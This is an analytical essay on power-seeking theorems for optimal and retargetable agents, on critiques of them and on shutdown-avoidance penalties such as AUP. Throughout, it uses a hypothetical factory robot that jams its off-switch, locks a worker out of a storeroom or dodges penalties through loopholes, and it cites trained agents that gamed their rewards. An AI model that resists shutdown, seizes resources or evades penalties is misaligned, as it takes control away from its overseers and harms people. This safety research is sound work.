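In the paper that defined POWER, Turner and colleagues proved theorems about what optimal agents do under most goals. They took any reward function, considered every way of reassigning its rewards to states, and compared how many of the resulting functions favor each of two options. No theorem could show that optimal agents seek power under every goal, because a different goal distribution can reverse which of two situations offers more POWER.

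### Counting versions of a goal

Permuting a reward function reassigns its rewards among the states. The reward function's orbit is the set of all versions that permutations can produce. For example, if a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the others, its orbit has one version per state. A goal distribution also has an orbit, and each member comes from applying one permutation to every reward function in the distribution. The independent uniform distribution treats all states alike, so it is the only member of its orbit.

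Turner and colleagues describe the comparison as a vote. Each version of a goal in an orbit counts as a vote for the option that does better under it, or as an abstention if the two options do equally well. A comparison holds "for most" goals if, in every orbit, the favored option gets at least as many votes as the other.

This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one, because a tie is enough. It is also demanding, because the favored option must at least tie in every orbit. The independent uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, so the comparison has to hold for that distribution itself.

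The robot described earlier can either accept permanent shutdown or jam its off-switch and settle in one of three rooms, here called A, B and C. If it maximizes its long-run average reward, only the rewards of these four outcomes matter. The rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a room has the highest reward, so jamming the switch is optimal.

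| Rewards of the four outcomes | Versions | Votes for being off | Votes for the rooms | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 24 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| One worth 1, three worth 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two worth 1, two worth 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Three worth 1, one worth 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All the same | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The versions that favor shutdown never outnumber those that favor the rooms, but the versions that favor the rooms aren't always a majority. If three outcomes are worth 1, for example, most versions are indifferent between jamming the switch and accepting shutdown.

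### Why the smaller branch can't win

We can show, without listing the versions, that at least as many favor jamming the switch as favor being off. If we take any version in which being off has the highest reward and swap that reward with room A's, room A becomes the best outcome, so the new version favors jamming the switch. Swapping the two rewards again restores the original, so two different versions can't turn into the same one. Each version that favors being off therefore has its own partner among those that favor jamming the switch.

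The general proof uses the same pairing and works whenever the larger branch contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one. To define this exactly, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the discounted time the agent expects to spend in each state. The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller if we can swap the names of some states in pairs so that every combination of these times available in the smaller branch is also available in the larger.

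The corridor and the workshop from the earlier examples illustrate this requirement. In the corridor, the robot can stay put or keep alternating between the corridor and the turntable. If it can walk both ways between the workshop and the storeroom, it can stay in the workshop, keep alternating between the two rooms, or move to the storeroom and stay there. If we swap the corridor with the workshop and the turntable with the storeroom, both of the corridor's patterns appear among the workshop's three. The workshop therefore has at least as much POWER as the corridor for most versions of every bounded goal distribution, at every discount rate (Proposition 6.6).

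The workshop's extra pattern, moving to the storeroom and staying there, is strictly best for some reward functions, so the comparison doesn't hold in reverse. If rewards are independent and identically distributed with a continuous distribution, the workshop has strictly more POWER whenever γ is between 0 and 1.

Proposition 6.9 extends the argument from states to actions. Suppose that action *a* leaves open a copy of everything the agent could do after action *b*. Then *a* seeks at least as much POWER as *b* for most goal distributions, if the agent can't return to its present state after *b*. Action *a* is also at least as likely to be optimal for most goal distributions, if the only way to reach the states that follow *a* or *b* is to take one of those actions, or an equivalent one, in the present state.

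Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies therefore tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, since doing so only removes options. The delivery robot does break its vase, but this doesn't contradict the proposition, which is about the number of reward functions and doesn't determine what is optimal for any particular one. Breaking the vase also saves the robot a step, and such a shortcut can prevent the two branches from matching exactly.

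### Where agents end up in the long run

Exact copies are hard to find when the route to an outcome matters. Theorem 6.13 avoids much of this difficulty by considering only agents that maximize average reward, for which the route makes no difference. Here, a long-run outcome is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the limit. For a robot that settles in room A, that share is 1 for room A and 0 for every other state.

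The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can bring about from its current state. It has two conditions:

- Swapping some states in pairs turns the smaller set into part of the larger one.
- The outcomes in these two sets share no states with any outcome outside them that could be strictly best for some reward function.

For each version of a goal distribution, we then compare the probability that the best average reward is attainable within the larger set with the probability that it is attainable within the smaller set. The theorem is that, for every goal distribution, the probability for the larger set is higher in at least as many versions as it is lower. If the larger set also has an outcome outside the copy that is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse claim is false.

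The pairing depends on the condition on shared states. Without that condition, a swap that moves high rewards into the larger set might also raise the value of a third outcome, possibly above that of either set.

Regular environments often satisfy the theorem's conditions. If a building has three similar rooms and the robot can stand still anywhere, each room's outcomes are a relabeled copy of any other's. Average-optimal robots therefore tend to end up in one of the first two rooms rather than the third.

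The result about shutdown is a special case, Corollary 6.14. Suppose the agent can reach one state with certainty and stay there forever, and could do the same with at least one other state. Then, for most goal distributions, an average-optimal agent is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as to stay in the first state. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false.

The corollary applies equally to a spot in the middle of the factory floor. Average-optimal robots tend not to stand on that spot forever, but they may well cross it. Shutdown is different because designers often model it as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave. An agent that ends up elsewhere must never have shut down, so average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

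Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player flees from ghosts through a maze. In one position, moving left runs into a ghost and ends the game, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

### More POWER but less often optimal

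An action can lead to more POWER than another but be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues proved this with a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The two comparisons agree at a simple fork, where each action leads to its own set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. In that case, Theorem 6.13 and a matching result about POWER favor the same action.

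The following arrangement gives the same numbers. From an entrance, the robot can step into a lobby or climb to a loft. From the lobby it must go to room A or room B, where it stays permanently. In the loft it can stay or drop to the lobby, but it can't climb back up. Rewards are independent and uniform, and γ approaches 1.

From the loft, the robot can settle in any of three places, so its POWER there is 3/4. From the lobby it can settle in two, so its POWER is 2/3. But climbing to the loft first is optimal only if the loft has the highest reward of the three places, which is true for a third of all goals. For the other two thirds, room A or room B is best, and the detour uses a step that the robot could have spent there.

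POWER and optimality probability disagree because only POWER accounts for how much a robot loses by taking the worse action. For goals that favor the loft, a robot that enters the lobby loses an average of 0.25 at every later step. For goals that favor a room, a robot that climbs to the loft loses about 0.375 once. Over a long future, that single loss is negligible, so POWER reflects only the gain of 0.25 for the one goal in three that favors the loft. Averaged over all goals, this gain is 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Optimality probability counts only which action is better for each goal. Turner and colleagues compare the two measures to a mean and a median.

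A state with more POWER isn't necessarily optimal more often, and choosing a different goal distribution doesn't change this. In the limit, the loft offers every long-run outcome that the lobby does and one more, so it has at least as much POWER under every bounded goal distribution. The claim that climbing is optimal for most goals still fails, because it would have to hold outright for independent uniform rewards, and it does not.

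The example also shows why Theorem 6.13 is about where an agent ends up. An agent that maximized only its long-run average reward would be indifferent to one extra step, so it could climb to the loft first whatever its goal. The probability of 1/3 applies to an agent with a discount rate just below 1, for which the extra step still breaks the tie.

### Limits of the optimality theorems

The theorems cover only finite environments that the agent observes fully, whereas most real tasks involve hidden information. They also assume optimal policies, which training rarely produces in complex environments. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold for tasks with hidden information and for suboptimal policies, but had not shown it.

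The discount rate also limits the results. If one state has strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also has more at discount rates close to 1, but Turner and colleagues left the corresponding link for average-optimal behavior to future work.

The symmetries can also fail in ways that seem unimportant. Suppose a robot that is switched off goes to a museum or a scrapyard with equal probability. No relabeling can turn this gamble into the certainty of staying in room A, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies to the choice between shutdown and the rooms. A direct count would still favor the rooms, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The paper mentions irregular randomness as an obstacle and expresses hope for later results about almost similar sets of outcomes.

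The theorems count all versions of a reward function equally, which is their most important limit for predicting behavior. Each of the 24 reward functions has the same weight in the tally of 18 to 6. But a designer who wants the robot to accept shutdown will try to write one of the 6, and if the designer succeeds nine times in ten, the robot will jam the switch only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may be hard to find versions that don't reward harmful power-seeking, and that someone with no information about a reward function should expect it to reward power-seeking when the theorems apply.

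The abstract of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* goes further than the theorems, suggesting that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most goals conflict with human ones. This inference turns a count of reward functions into a probability. That probability depends on how designers and training processes select reward functions, which the theorems don't cover.

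The theorems also do not show that an agent would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they had no formal account of when seeking POWER reduces other agents' power.

### Agents that don't optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), also the fifth chapter of Turner's thesis, addresses two of these limits by removing the assumption of optimality and measuring how strong the tendencies are.

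They replaced the optimal agent with any rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each set of outcomes. Suppose that under some reward functions, a rule is more likely to choose shutdown than a room. The rule is retargetable from shutdown to the rooms if a single permutation turns every such reward function into one under which the rule is more likely to choose a room. The earlier pairing argument then applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the agent being optimal.

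Turner and Tadepalli proved that more symmetries imply a stronger tendency, a question the earlier paper had left open. Suppose n permutations each turn a reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors the rooms. If the new reward functions are all distinct and allowed as parameters, the rooms get at least n times as many votes as shutdown. In the robot's case, we can swap the reward for being off with that of room A, B or C, so n is 3. This matches the table of votes, in which the rooms always have at least three times as many votes as being off.

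The table below applies four rules to the same choice, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

| Rule | Versions in which shutdown is more likely | Versions in which a room is more likely | Retargetable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest reward | 6 | 18 | Yes |
| Choose the outcome with the lowest reward | 6 | 18 | Yes |
| Choose one of the four outcomes at random | 0 | 24 | Yes |
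| Always accept shutdown | 24 | 0 | No |

A robot that picks the worst outcome for its goal avoids shutdown as often as one that picks the best. The random robot avoids it with a probability of 3/4 under every version because there are more rooms. In these cases, the tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from skill at pursuing goals, though an agent does need some skill to bring about the outcome it picks.

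The tendency also depends on what the parameter assigns rewards to. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player explores a temple full of traps. At the start, the player can go left, right, up or down, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If rewards depend only on the first action, a reward-maximizing rule selects one of the other four actions in at least four times as many versions as it selects going down, so the player usually dies. If rewards depend on what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, a planner tends to keep the player alive and leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it.

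A learning algorithm must also be able to find an outcome before we can retarget it towards that outcome. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items in the temple will make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and learns to stay in the first one for a key. Swapping the rewards for the key and a sword in one of the other three rooms would then make it leave to fetch the sword.

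Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. The general claim is somewhat plausible, because an algorithm that can learn many tasks is more useful than one that can learn a single task, but it is not a theorem. It also assumes that changing the reward changes what the trained agent pursues, and they caution that training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximize its reward.

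They listed three situations in which their results are not a concern or don't apply: the system shares human interests, its decisions aren't retargetable, or they are retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes. They also did not yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

Equal counting remains a problem even with retargetability. We can restrict the parameters to reward functions that designers might plausibly choose, but the theorem then applies only if the permuted versions also belong to that restricted set. If designers always assign the highest of the four rewards to being off, every swap that would make the robot prefer a room produces a reward function they would never use. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the robot to jam the switch.

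## Whether the theorems support penalizing changes in power

One argument for AUP is that optimal agents tend to seek power, that power-seeking is dangerous, and that AUP penalizes changes in power. This argument needs five premises:

1. For most goals, an optimal agent gains power.
2. Trained systems behave enough like optimal agents for this to matter.
3. Agents that gain power in this way harm people.
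4. The AUP penalty measures the same kind of power.
5. Adding the penalty removes the agent's incentive to gain power.

The theorems mainly concern the first premise, and what they prove is slightly different from it.

### Keeping options and gaining power

The theorems compare actions with each other, so an action can seek more POWER than another and still leave the agent with less than it had. For example, the factory robot that jams its off-switch and settles in one of three rooms gains power only relative to being shut down, and it has lost an option it had the moment before.

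People who worry about power-seeking usually have larger gains in mind, such as an agent that accumulates resources at everyone else's expense. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that this would happen. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three easily confused claims. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The third, which arguments about catastrophe need, is that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

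An agent that is optimal for a single reward function is constrained only by that function, so it is likely to pursue power that is useful to it, though to what degree remains open. Thorstad argues that the shutdown results help to show that an agent already intent on disempowering people would resist being switched off, but not that agents are likely to want to disempower anyone.

According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, argues that some instrumental goals are useful for most final goals but doesn't count power-seeking among them. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds, in his formal work, that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering people could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also points out that a bias towards preserving options isn't a bias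 towards making them as secure as possible.

A patient optimal agent, however, can gain a lot from a little extra security. Suppose the robot has a 0.99 probability of keeping access to a storeroom, and locking up a worker would raise this to 0.999. For the half of goals that favor the storeroom over the robot's other room, locking up the worker adds an average of 0.003 to the reward per step. At γ = 0.999, that totals about 3, so the robot would give up nearly three steps of full reward to lock the worker up. Gallow's distinction matters more for agents that are less patient, or whose goals are set back by harm to the worker.

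### Dreamland

Thorstad also questions whether the shutdown problem is hard to fix. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland has twelve states and the robot's alternative is still to settle in one of three rooms, there are fifteen long-run outcomes. When all their rewards differ, the best outcome is in Dreamland under 12 of every 15 versions of the reward function, so an average-optimal robot enters Dreamland under 80% of versions. It would accept ordinary shutdown under only 25%. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 0.92 in Dreamland and 0.75 if it stays out.

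Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could solve the problem by telling them about it. If sophisticated agents would instead see that its states are all much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state, then the number of states is not a good guide to whether an agent accepts shutdown. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

The dilemma resembles the problem with goals about dust, where the robot's apparent power in a room depended on how the room was described. It is a strong objection to counting states without asking whether agents care about the differences between them. A defender of the theorems could count only outcomes that an agent values differently, and an agent probably has more of those on a factory floor than when switched off. But this defense requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the theorems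 were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Goals that come out of training

Thorstad calls the permutations of an agent's reward function motivationally inert, because the agent maximizes only the function it has. He finds it most natural to read the theorems as being about luck. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have had permuted values, and it would resist shutdown under most of them, so slightly different training might have produced an agent that resists.

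Training doesn't shuffle rewards, though. If designers train a robot to deliver carts and then change the training slightly, they are likely to get a robot with slightly different priorities. They are very unlikely to get one that values being off as much as the first valued deliveries.

Treating values as random is more reasonable for situations that never came up in training. Krakovna and Kramar, whose theorem Thorstad lists among the successors to the original results, took this approach to how a trained agent's goals might generalize. Suppose, for example, that training has fixed the values the robot places on the three rooms at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 but never exposed it to an off-switch. If its value for being off is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it will resist shutdown with probability 0.9.

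That number is only as good as the assumption of a uniform draw, and how goals extend to new situations is an empirical question. A robot that has learned to do what the workers ask would extend this to a request to shut down, so it would place a high value on being off when asked.

Thorstad reviews some of the evidence. One agent was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A third learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, but it kept chopping as fast as possible elsewhere and caused deforestation.

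Each of these agents did something its designers didn't want, but only the one with the keys looks much like a power-seeker. Keys had been useful for its task, and it kept collecting them after they stopped being useful. An agent could come to value money or access in the same way, without planning to use them for a further goal. The agent with the bucket is closer to the opposite of a power-seeker, since it made itself less able to see.

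Thorstad argues that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that more capable systems trained on a broad range of material will misgeneralize less. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model rejected the idea of giving everyone tumors to speed up research. This is good evidence that it can recognize what is wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about how an agent behaves after training on outcomes, because the question was hypothetical and the plan offered it no reward. The agents in *RLVP*, trained only on outcomes, completed their tasks while breaking rules.

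Tests of whether language models resist shutdown would give more direct evidence on the question, but how to interpret the results depends on the tests' design. If a model interferes with a shutdown only when it would otherwise leave a task unfinished, the theorems' explanation fits, since staying on serves the task. If it interferes just as often after finishing, the cause is something else, such as imitation of stories in its training data or confusion about its instructions. A useful test would therefore vary both whether the task is finished and how clearly the model is told to allow the shutdown.

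The theorem that Turner and Tadepalli proved for retargetable decision rules does not require optimal behavior, but applying it to a trained system still requires knowing how a change in reward changes what the system pursues. Turner later decided that he had misunderstood this effect of reward. He came to think that reward in training mostly sets how strongly each experience changes the system, and that it is a mistake to call it the system's goal. In his view, the paper on optimal policies made this mistake badly and the later one less so. He also conceded that he had been wrong to dismiss a critic who thought it misguided to reason about optimal policies at all.

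He did not withdraw the mathematics, and he still considered the theorems informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, a score they assign to the outcomes they expect. Neither the theorems nor the examples of tomatoes and keys help much in determining whether a given trained system has anything like such a function.

### From an agent's power to people's losses

The theorems describe one agent, so they don't determine whether the options the robot keeps come at a worker's expense. Turner and colleagues left that question open. They cited studies of two-player games in which an agent that minimized a human's empowerment behaved as an adversary, and other work in which agents that maximized it were helpful. These results suggest that losing options is bad for people, but they don't establish whether an agent pursuing its own options takes theirs.

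*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Turner, writing as TurnTrout, counted a goal as aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent becomes more patient, does what people want. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. It is an objective catastrophe if it does this to many agents with different goals, as an asteroid strike would.

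Turner derived the conjecture from two further claims. The first is that people who keep control over the future still have reasonably good long-term prospects. Human values may be complicated, but people with energy, time and resources can usually recover from a setback. The second is that agents realistically have an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for their own goals.

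He expected agents to come into conflict because they compete for resources. Two agents that both want coffee for themselves have the same reward function, but each cup that one drinks is lost to the other. Two agents that both want power compete in a similar way, because most of what either might want to do requires resources that the other could use. Most agents want something other than power itself, but they need many of the same resources.

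The conjecture allows for exceptions. An agent whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless. An agent that values hurting people would cause a catastrophe as an end in itself, and one that mismanages a power grid might set off a nuclear war by accident. Turner also set aside the risks that arise when many parties deploy such agents at once.

Competition for resources is a good reason to expect some conflict, but the same gain in power for an agent can hurt people or help them. Suppose the robot is in a room where it can stay, the worker is in another room, and both rooms are next to a storeroom that the two could share.

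In the first case, the worker is about to lock the robot out of the storeroom, and the robot can take the key and lock the worker out instead. In the second, the storeroom door is about to jam shut for good, and the robot can wedge it open for both of them. With independent uniform rewards and γ near 1, each action raises the robot's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3 compared with doing nothing. The worker's POWER, calculated in the same way, falls from 2/3 to 1/2 in the first case and rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in the second.

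Thorstad makes a similar point about the definition of power. An agent seeks POWER by putting itself in a better position to achieve goals, and it could do that to benefit humanity or save the whales. The amount of harm depends on what the agent wants, what it has to take, and from whom.

The conjecture also has a gap where it is supposed to support a penalty. Turner reasoned that if catastrophes come from power-seeking, an agent without that incentive won't cause one. A reader objected that this was fallacious because "if A then B" doesn't imply "if not A then not B". Turner replied that he was using the contrapositive: if a catastrophic policy must be due to power-seeking, then without power-seeking there is no catastrophic policy.

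That reply is valid for a rule without exceptions, but the conjecture is about a tendency. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, 890 of them because of power-seeking. A perfect remedy for power-seeking would be a large improvement, but it would still leave 10 catastrophic goals. The rest of the argument depends on how close the penalty comes to a perfect remedy.

### Whether the penalty tracks the power in the theorems

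The penalty matches the theorems most closely when the auxiliary goals are drawn independently at random, as in the gridworlds, because the theorems' comparisons of POWER are then guaranteed to hold for that distribution itself. If an action leaves the robot a copy of every option it would have after a no-op, plus others, the robot's average power is higher after the action, and the attainable utility distance reflects the gain.

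With other auxiliary goals, the penalty can differ from the change in power. The penalty also matches that change less closely if the agent prepares its gains in advance, acts through a subagent, or has abilities that its learned Q-values don't reflect.

Even where the match is good, the theorems determine only which action seeks more POWER, while the penalty also depends on how much more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that the usefulness of power is a better guide to the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such agents' POWER is close to its maximum, so even a large gain in options barely changes it. With independent uniform rewards, increasing the number of attainable outcomes from 99 to 999 produces a normalized distance of only 0.009, even if the baseline registers the whole gain.

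The distance between keeping three rooms and being switched off is 0.35, almost 40 times as large. A penalty based on random goals is therefore weakest for the agents for which the general argument is most predictive. Other auxiliary goals might not have this defect, but the designer would have to find them.

### Why counting permutations can't test the penalty

Adding the penalty to a task reward produces a new reward function. Most permutations of that function may still favor power-seeking, but this wouldn't prove that the penalty fails, because the designer built the function to be unusual and permuting it undoes the design.

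The choice between shutdown and three rooms shows this. Let the long-run rewards be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the rooms and 0 for being off. With independent uniform auxiliary goals and γ near 1, jamming the switch at the last moment has a normalized penalty of 0.35λ. Ignoring small penalties for later movement, the robot is left with these values:

| Weight λ | Room A | Room B | Room C | Off | What the robot does |
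|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | Jams the switch |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 | 0 | Accepts shutdown |

Each row contains four different numbers, so a room has the highest value in 18 of the 24 permutations of each row. The count is the same for the penalty that fails and the penalty that works, so a designer can't use it to tell them apart.

Permuting only the task reward gives a more informative count, since a designer would use AUP with a fixed penalty and a task reward that might be wrong. The results below use the same four rewards.

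| Weight λ | Penalty for jamming | Versions in which the robot accepts shutdown | Versions in which it jams the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 24 | 0 |

At λ = 2, the robot chooses shutdown for more tasks than it chooses the rooms. A decision rule that is retargetable from shutdown to the rooms can't produce this result, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem no longer applies. The penalty has made the robot's response to the off-switch depend less on its task, as the designer intended.

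This result comes from calculating the penalty in one particular environment, and it depends on the details. If the task rewards were ten times as large, the robot would jam the switch in 18 versions even at λ = 3. If the robot could disable the switch one step earlier, it would avoid nearly all of the penalty, and every row would return to 6 and 18. No theorem about permutations rules out either possibility.

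A system trained on the penalized reward may also learn to pursue something else, whereas a planner that calculates its objective before each action takes the penalty into account by construction. Getting a trained system to adopt the objective used in training is known as the inner alignment problem. Turner said on AXRP that the approach doesn't address this problem. Partly because of his theorems, he had also come to doubt that maximizing an objective was the right way to think about building safe AI.

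The theorems are most relevant to agents that optimize an objective over outcomes. Adding a penalty to that objective will influence them, but they are also the agents most likely to find the easiest way around it. Weaker or less goal-directed systems may never find the loopholes, though the theorems also give less reason to expect those systems to seek power.

### What the theorems add to the case

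The argument for a catastrophe sets a higher standard than a designer needs. A precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Let q be the probability that an agent without the penalty would seize power harmfully, H the cost if it did, and e the share of this expected harm that the penalty would prevent. If the penalty costs c in lost performance, using it is worthwhile when

q × e × H > c

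If H is 1,000, c is 10 and q is 0.05, the penalty has to prevent more than a fifth of the expected harm. If q is 0.5, it has to prevent only more than a fiftieth. The theorems can raise a reasonable person's estimate of q, especially if that person had assumed that only an agent with a human-like appetite for power would resist shutdown. An agent that plans well and has a goal nobody has checked would ordinarily resist shutdown because it can do more while it is on.

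The theorems provide no estimate of e. The evidence on e comes from the bound relating the penalty to average power, the gridworld and SafeLife experiments, and the known loopholes. If e were zero, no value of q would justify the penalty. Proofs that power-seeking is common are therefore a reason to look for a remedy, but they support other remedies, such as a more reliable off-switch, as much as they support the penalty.

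The performance lost to the penalty, c, matters too. Turner thought that impact measures sacrifice a lot of performance, and that competing developers would be under pressure to weaken them. A strong argument for the danger might help developers resist that pressure, which would be a real, though indirect, contribution.

### A case that needs no theorem

Turner proposed AUP before he and his co-authors published the theorems, and his original argument was about mistakes in specifying goals. In the 2018 post, he compared an agent with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely and then does badly on new data. Similarly, an agent that fits the world too closely to a slightly wrong goal leaves the world unsuitable for the right one. Statisticians add a penalty for complexity to prevent overfitting, and AUP adds a penalty for making other goals harder to achieve.

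This argument requires some probability that the goal is wrong, and something that the agent could spoil. Suppose there is a probability q that, just after its first action, the factory robot will learn that the workers wanted the vase on a shelf and not the cart at the loading bay. Rolling straight ahead is worth 0.9 if the delivery was the right goal and 0 if it wasn't. Going round is worth 0.81 and 0.729. The detour is better when

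0.729 × q > 0.09 × (1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 11%. Nothing in the calculation depends on what most reward functions favor, and the robot doesn't have to be the kind of agent that seeks power.

The post also included a small theorem: if an action changes the attainable utility of the agent's own goal, it also changes that of at least one other goal. A reader found the proof unclear and pointed out that one can construct such a goal by hand. The theorem suggests that an agent can't improve its prospects without affecting a complete set of auxiliary goals. The penalty could still be small, since the affected goal could be one among a vast number.

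Uncertainty about the goal is a better argument for preserving abilities than for refusing to gain them, as the delayed specification game showed. The argument for penalizing gains is that people need to be able to stop the agent. But this argument doesn't require a theorem about most goals, because a designer who knows the task reward can check directly whether it gives the agent an incentive to resist. Once the worker's hand is on the switch, the factory robot can make its delivery only by jamming the switch, so it has an incentive to resist regardless of what other robots would do.

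When the environment is too complicated or the agent's real goal is unknown, nobody can make that check, and the theorems are useful as a default expectation. How much to trust that expectation depends on how the goal arose, which was Thorstad's point about permutations.

### Protecting human power directly

A designer worried that people will lose power could measure people's power rather than the agent's. AUP uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy for it. The drawback, as Heitzig and Potham point out, is that AUP measures what an action rules out from the agent's perspective and doesn't measure human capability.

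In the two storeroom cases, AUP penalizes the robot equally for locking the worker out and for keeping the door open for both of them. It also has no term for gains that go to someone else. Turner acknowledged that even his idealized version of AUP would not directly penalize an agent for making its user more powerful, for instance by inventing a better solar cell that enriches the user at other people's expense.

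*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes giving the robot no task reward. Its objective is instead a combined measure of present and future human power, and it forms no beliefs about what anyone wants. Its estimates of what each person could attain allow for people's habits, limited rationality and expectations of each other.

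If the worker's two goals are to be in one room and to be in the other, locking the worker out lowers their power from 1 bit to 0 on the logarithmic scale. Wedging the door open raises it from 0 bits to 1. The robot would avoid the first action and choose the second.

The sum over people gives more weight to those with little power. With the parameters that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the robot adds up 1/2ʷ over everyone, where w is a person's power in bits, and prefers situations with a lower total. Two workers with 2 bits each give a total of 0.5. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the total is about 1.06, which is much worse even though the workers have the same number of bits between them.

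The robot also has an incentive to make commitments. Its model assumes that people plan for the worst thing it might do, unless it has ruled that out. If it promises to respond to a command in a fixed way, people who rely on the promise can attain more goals. The robot is supposed to optimize softly, choosing better actions more often without always taking the best one, to protect against errors in the measure.

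This approach addresses the harm itself, so it doesn't rely on the conjecture that an agent's gains are people's losses. But it needs a model of the world that includes people, their behavior and a suitable list of goals, and a mistake in any of these could mislead a robot that is trying to increase the measure. Under AUP, an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing, even if its auxiliary goals are wrong.

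Heitzig and Potham conclude only that softly maximizing such a measure might be beneficial, and safer than objectives based directly on utility. They expect the robot to follow orders and accept correction, but also to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, since it can help people only while it is working. Whether it would let a worker switch it off therefore depends on how the measure weighs the worker's ability to do so against what the robot could still do for people if it stayed on.
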